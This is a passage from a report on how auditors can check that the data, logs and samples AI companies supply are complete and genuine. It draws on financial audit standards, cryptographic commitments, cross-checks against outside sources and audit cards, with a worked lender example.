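All four methods can run a calculation correctly on the wrong records. A commitment stops a company from changing its file later, but the company can still commit to invented records. An enclave will attest to the hash of whatever file the company loads. Bicakci makes a similar point about AI systems that help score grant applications, where attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used but not whether the score was fair.

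A company could also pass the audit with one model and deploy another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare the danger to Volkswagen's emissions software. The third stage of Attestable Audits closes the gap for users who talk to the model inside an enclave, but the company then has to pay for enclaves every day, not only during the audit. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined's safeguards against deleted logs and swapped models were still only planned.

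Test data can mislead even when they are real and complete. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that the result of a valid proof on data the company knew beforehand may not hold for new data. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly exposed to this problem, and they recommend testing on fresh data chosen independently of the model.

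Researchers have paid less attention to where the data come from. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) found that most work covered a model's outputs and few studies covered data preparation. Balan and colleagues knew of no system that could prove every stage, from data collection to the answer a user receives.

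The lender from earlier shows what can go wrong. It approved 3,000 of 5,000 applicants in one group and 2,250 of 5,000 in the other, a gap of 15 percentage points. Its staff then entered 1,000 refusals in the second group as "withdrawn". Suppose the lender commits to the remaining 9,000 records and proves in zero knowledge that the gap is no more than 5 points. In the committed file,

gap = 3,000/5,000 − 2,250/4,000 = 60% − 56.25% = 3.75 points

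so the proof is valid. The auditor can check it a hundred times without finding anything wrong. The other three methods would also give 3.75 points if the lender supplied the same file.

The hashes that customers send under OATH would expose the omission. The auditor would have 10,000 hashes, one from each applicant who received a decision, but the lender would have committed to only 9,000 records, so the auditor could see that 1,000 decisions were missing without reading any applications. The auditor could also check whether the "withdrawn" label was accurate, because people who withdrew before a decision would have had no hash to send.

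The lender might instead include the 1,000 records but alter some of them. To reduce the gap from 15 points to 5, it would have to turn 500 of the second group's refusals into approvals, and none of those records would match the applicants' hashes. If the auditor checked 100 random decisions from each group, the chance of catching the lender would be at least 99.4% by OATH's formula.

This protection works only if the hashes reach the auditor by a route that the lender does not control. If the lender's app sends them, the app can leave out the 1,000 hashes for the missing records. The auditor also needs to know that the applicants are real people. OATH assumes that nobody can create fake customers. If the lender could, it might add 1,112 invented applicants to the second group and approve them all. The group's approval rate would rise to 55%, the gap would fall just below 5 points, and every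 record would still have a matching hash.

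## How can an auditor check that supplied evidence is complete and genuine?

Financial auditors also have to form opinions from records that the audited company keeps and hands over. A company that wants to look profitable can invent sales or leave out bills, much as the lender left out refusals. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Many other countries use versions of the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs).

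### How financial auditors test a company's records

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, auditors who use information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. Information from a knowledgeable outsider generally counts as more reliable than information from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly counts for more than evidence obtained through someone else. Asking employees is never enough by itself. Auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, which Meng's formula for selected data also implies.

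A company may give its auditor electronic records that it received from outsiders, such as customers' orders. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how the company received and processed such records, and to test either whether the company altered them or the company's controls. An AI auditor would need to do the same for test results that a developer forwards from an outside laboratory.

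Auditors test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To check that recorded sales are real, an auditor picks entries from the company's books and looks for the orders and deliveries behind them. This test can't reveal a sale that nobody recorded. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor looking for omissions has to start from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents.

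An auditor could therefore read all 9,000 of the lender's records without discovering the 1,000 that it left out as "withdrawn". The auditor might find them by checking the file against a list from another source. If the lender asks a credit agency about each applicant, the agency's record of those enquiries will include the people missing from the file. One in five of the second group's applicants is missing, so if the auditor picked 20 of that group's names at random from the agency's list, the chance that all 20 would be in the lender's file is only about 1%.

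Auditors can also compare the file with a total that someone compiled for another purpose. If the lender numbers its applications from 1 to 10,000, a file of 9,000 will have gaps in the numbering. If a chatbot developer charges by the token, its logs should match its billing totals. The company produces those totals too, but falsifying them would mean overcharging or undercharging customers.

Once auditors have evidence that the records are complete, they draw the sample themselves. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, requires every item to have a chance of selection. Auditors may also pick out suspicious or unusually large items, but under AS 1105 they can't project the results from those items to the full set of records.

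If the company can't produce an item in the sample and no other test is suitable, the FRC requires the auditor to count the item as an error. Suppose an auditor draws 300 chatbot conversations, the developer can't find four of them, and the other 296 contain nothing harmful. Counting the four as harmful raises the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations from about 1% to about 3%. The PCAOB lets auditors ignore missing items if counting them as errors would not change their conclusion, but asks them to consider whether the reason the items are missing casts doubt on management's honesty.

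The British standard makes an exception for items that the test doesn't apply to, such as a cancelled cheque. If the auditor is satisfied that the company cancelled it properly, the auditor replaces it with another cheque in the sample. An auditor could treat "withdrawn" applications the same way, replacing those that applicants really withdrew and counting the rest as refusals.

Auditors can also write to the people on the other side of a transaction, a procedure accountants call *confirmation*. Under the PCAOB's AS 2310, the auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request and receives the answer directly, so the company cannot alter either. The request may state the expected answer or leave it blank. A blank form may give more reliable evidence because recipients must supply the answer themselves, though fewer people reply. The lender's auditor could write to 100 of the "withdrawn" applicants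 and ask what happened to their applications, without using the word "withdrawn".

### What auditors write when a company refuses access

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, sets out what happens when managers restrict an audit. The auditors ask them to lift the restriction. If the managers refuse, the auditors normally tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If they find none, their next step depends on what the missing evidence could hide:

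- Undetected errors might be *material* (large enough to matter to readers) but limited in their reach. The auditors then give a *qualified opinion*, which accepts the accounts except for the possible effects of the missing evidence.
- The errors might be both material and *pervasive*, affecting much of the accounts or something fundamental to understanding them. The auditors then withdraw, or, if they cannot, issue a *disclaimer*, which states that they express no opinion.

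Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client has imposed significant restrictions on the audit. A qualified opinion must use the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is too weak. The exception must also refer to the possible effects on the accounts, not just to the restriction. An AI auditor following this rule could not write only "except that we did not see 1,000 applications", but would also have to explain that those applications could change the result.

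In the lender's case, the 1,000 missing decisions could reverse the result. The disparate impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08, so the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion on whether it reaches 0.8. If only 50 of the refusals had been missing, the ratio would have been between 0.75 and 0.77, and the auditor could have reported a failure without seeing them. A qualified opinion would suit a case where the missing files all came from one small branch and could not change the lender's overall result.

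IAASA also forbids auditors from approving one part of the accounts in a report that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole. A similar rule for AI audits would stop a developer from advertising a favourable paragraph from a report that reached no overall conclusion.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An auditor can ask banks, customers and suppliers for their records of a company's transactions, but often only the company that runs an AI system has a full record of the system's decisions. A chatbot's users may have copies of their own conversations, but a user who received wrong medical advice may not know it was wrong.

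Financial auditors can also tolerate small errors, since a mistake in a $10 invoice will not change anyone's view of a large company. AI auditors can tolerate them when checking an average, such as a hiring program's parity gap, but not when checking the claim that a chatbot never helps anyone make a nerve agent, because a single missing conversation could disprove it.

Company accounts cover a fixed period, whereas an AI system may change soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

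AI auditors also agree less about what they are doing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

A written standard would help only if it were specific enough. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined five public audit reports on software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. It found that auditors could satisfy the relevant standard, ASB 018, without achieving its purpose, partly because the standard was vaguely worded and left key concepts undefined.

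The rules of financial auditing are also fairly general. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the ISAs, proposed stronger requirements for judging whether evidence is relevant and reliable, basing them on principles rather than particular technologies (IAASB, 2026). General principles are safer in a profession with established training and inspectors who check its work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a body like the PCAOB that could hold AI auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation.

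The biggest difference may be what happens after a refusal. A listed company needs an opinion that investors will accept, so its auditor can use the threat of a disclaimer as leverage. Auditors under New York's hiring law lack this leverage because an employer can look for someone less demanding. An AI auditor can use the same wording as a disclaimer, but it will matter only if a regulator or a customer treats it as a failure to pass.

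### Does the sample look like the rest of the data?

An AI auditor often has to work with a sample the company drew. A *representativeness test* compares that sample with the full data, or with an independent reference such as the totals a lender reports to its regulator. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) considers a case where the auditor sees only the sample but a supervisor, such as a banking regulator, can access the full data.

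The supervisor can draw many random samples from the full data, each the same size as the company's sample, and record how far each one differs from the full data. If the company's sample differs by more than nearly all of them, it is probably not random. Suppose the lender approved 52.5% of its 10,000 applicants, but 58% of the 500 in its sample. The approval rate in random samples of 500 has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so only about one in 85 would be this far from the full data's rate in either direction. In random samples of 50, the standard deviation would be about 7 points, and a rate of 58% would not be unusual.

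Lafargue and colleagues showed that a sample chosen to mislead can sometimes pass such tests and still hide a disparity. A failed test is therefore much better evidence that a sample was hand-picked than a passed test is that it was supplied honestly.

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to access the full data or request more. They also recommend large samples, which they consider the most effective protection. In their experiments, a company could hide less when the sample contained 20% of its records than when it contained 10%. They also recommend combining several tests, because each detects different kinds of discrepancy.

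Combining tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Lafargue and colleagues used seven tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and in one analysis treated a sample as manipulated if it failed any of them. If the tests were independent, an honest company would fail at least one about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but a supervisor should still set a stricter threshold for each test before accusing anyone.

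A supervisor who can open the full data could skip the sample and measure the disparity directly. The tests are still useful for showing that a company supplied a misleading file, which may be an offence in itself, and for warning an auditor who has used the same sample to study other questions.

### Checking one source against another

Some platforms give auditors and researchers data through an API, an official interface that programs can use to request records. Because the platform runs the API, it could supply data that differs from what users see. To check, auditors can compare the API data with copies of the platform's public pages that they collect automatically (*scraping*). They can also ask users to donate their own records or to install software that records what appears on their screens.

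*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since updated) reports that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. As with Facebook's research data, these discrepancies alone do not show whether anyone meant to deceive.

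The alternative sources have their own weaknesses, since a platform can block scrapers and people who donate their data are rarely typical users. Even an atypical donor can expose a false record if the platform's file contains a different answer from the one on the donor's screen. But the differences between donors and other users matter when the auditor estimates how much of the file is wrong, because people with embarrassing conversations may be the least willing to share them.

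Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an auditor who can query only one official interface cannot detect when a platform sends false answers that meet the fairness threshold. The auditor can detect this by comparing the answers with a source the platform does not control, even if the two are hard to match. One source might list users' names while the other records their gender, so the auditor has to guess gender from names.

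Some mismatches will then be the auditor's own mistakes. If the auditor matches a share p of cases correctly, and the platform falsifies a share γ (gamma) of its answers, then

mismatch rate = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

Suppose the auditor compares 200 answers and matches 95% of them correctly. An honest platform would produce about 10 mismatches and would reach 16 less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can treat 16 or more as suspicious. A platform that falsified 10% of its answers would produce about 28 and almost certainly be caught, while one that falsified 3% would produce about 15 and escape about half the time. If the auditor matched only 80% correctly, an honest platform would produce about 40 mismatches and one that falsified 10% would produce about 52, so the auditor would catch the falsification only about two times in three.

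In a simulation on the Adult census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. They detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 cases out of a budget of 750 queries.

The auditor must not rely on the platform to estimate how often the matching fails. If the platform in the example persuaded the auditor to expect errors in 14% of cases, 28 mismatches in 200 would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend estimating the error rate from outside sources such as censuses and surveys.

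The method works better for systems that make yes-or-no decisions than for chatbots. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor would find many mismatches even if the developer were honest. The auditor would have to compare something steadier, such as how often the chatbot refuses a certain kind of request.

### Why auditors keep some tests secret

Passing an audit proves little if the platform knew every test in advance. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor privately collect cases with known correct answers and check whether the platform's answers are about as accurate as an honest platform's would be.

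Suppose a social network's moderation system removes too many posts in one dialect. An auditor establishes which posts in a test set the network should remove, then submits the set, which has 100 posts in each of two dialects and the same mix of harmless-looking and harmful posts in both. The real system would leave up 60 posts in the first dialect and 45 in the second. To appear fair, the network reports that it would leave up 60 in each, reversing 15 removals in the second dialect.

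If the real system is right about 90% of the posts, and about 90% of those removals, the reversals turn 13 or 14 right answers into wrong ones and correct only one or two, so the network's accuracy falls to about 84%. An auditor with good reason to expect at least 87% would notice the problem, but one who accepts anything above 80% would miss it, and one who requires 92% would fail even an honest network. The auditor therefore needs to know how accurate such systems normally are.

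Right answers are also easier to establish for some tasks than others. People can agree that a post breaks a rule, but nobody learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

Secrecy also disadvantages the company under audit, because it can't point out a mistake in a test it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues, for example, found serious faults in their own testing software. The auditor could disclose the test cases after reaching a provisional verdict and give the company time to object, but would then need new cases for the next audit.

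### Making deception harder and riskier

A company can edit its records after learning what an auditor wants to see. To rule this out, a regulator could require the company to commit to its logs in advance, as in a zero-knowledge audit. At the end of each day, the company would hash every record, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remained, and send the regulator that hash and the number of records. An auditor could later pick records at random. To prove that a record belonged to a day's log of a million, the company would have to reveal that record and about 20 hashes.

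The company would have to omit or falsify a conversation on the day it took place, without knowing which records would later interest an auditor. Users who kept copies of their conversations could check that the log included them.

Committed logs are hard to reconcile with privacy. People may ask a company to delete their conversations, and the auditor can't read a deleted record even though its hash remains. The auditor would have to verify the deletion requests or count the deleted records as missing. The company would also have to keep sensitive data longer than it otherwise might, which would leave more data exposed to theft.

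Unannounced requests leave less time to prepare. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to give platforms advance notice, which lets a platform change its model or its answers during the audit. A regulator could announce the audit without saying which week's records it will request, then allow a day or two to produce them. Staff would have to interrupt other work and might fail to remove personal details in their hurry. They would also need a reliable way to verify who was asking, because a thief could pose as an auditor with an urgent request.

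Even with surprise requests, auditors can't ask for a file they don't know exists, so they also need information from employees. An employee's disclosure ended Volkswagen's deception, and leaked documents exposed Meta's preparations for regulators' searches. A confidential channel to the auditor would let employees report a missing dataset without going to the press. It would need staff to investigate the reports, some of which would be mistaken or malicious, and legal protection for employees who risk their jobs. A tip is best treated as a reason to look for other evidence, and a lack of tips doesn't show that the supplied evidence is complete or genuine.

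A penalty deters false evidence only if its size multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds what the company gains by hiding a fault. If hiding the fault is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine must be above $1 billion. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in the criminal case over its false report. The cross-checks above raise the chance of discovery, so smaller fines can deter.

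Very heavy fines may also lead honest companies to have lawyers review every page and to hand over as little as possible. A regulator could reserve the heaviest fines for deliberate deception and impose a smaller one for any seriously incomplete file, whatever the reason. This would punish some honest mistakes, but the regulator would not have to prove intent to impose the smaller fine.

### What an audit report should state

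Readers can judge an audit on restricted data only if they know about the restrictions. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. An *audit card* covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be out of date
- how they evaluated it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
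- who selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how to request corrections

Throughout the card, the auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They can redact sensitive details.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information on a subject) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen gave no information about access, and none gave a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid, and 17 gave no information about this.

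These scores measure disclosure, so a poor evaluation could score well if its report disclosed its weaknesses. In many of the reports, developers also described tests of their own models, so the reader already knows who chose and paid the testers. Access still matters in those cases, because a company's testers may not have had the final version of the model or enough time to test it.

When an audit relies on restricted data, the report's section on access should also state who chose the data, what population they came from, how many records that population contains, and what the company refused to provide. Transluce has promised to publish any such refusals by OpenAI. The auditor should write this section. In financial auditing, the PCAOB does not let the client describe the scope of the audit in a note to its own accounts, because that description is the auditor's responsibility.

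The lender's auditor would need only a few lines to report that the lender chose the 9,000 records from 10,000 applications and refused to open the 1,000 it had marked "withdrawn", all of them from the second group. With those facts and the approval counts, a reader could calculate the full range of possible ratios, even if the auditor had reported only 0.94.
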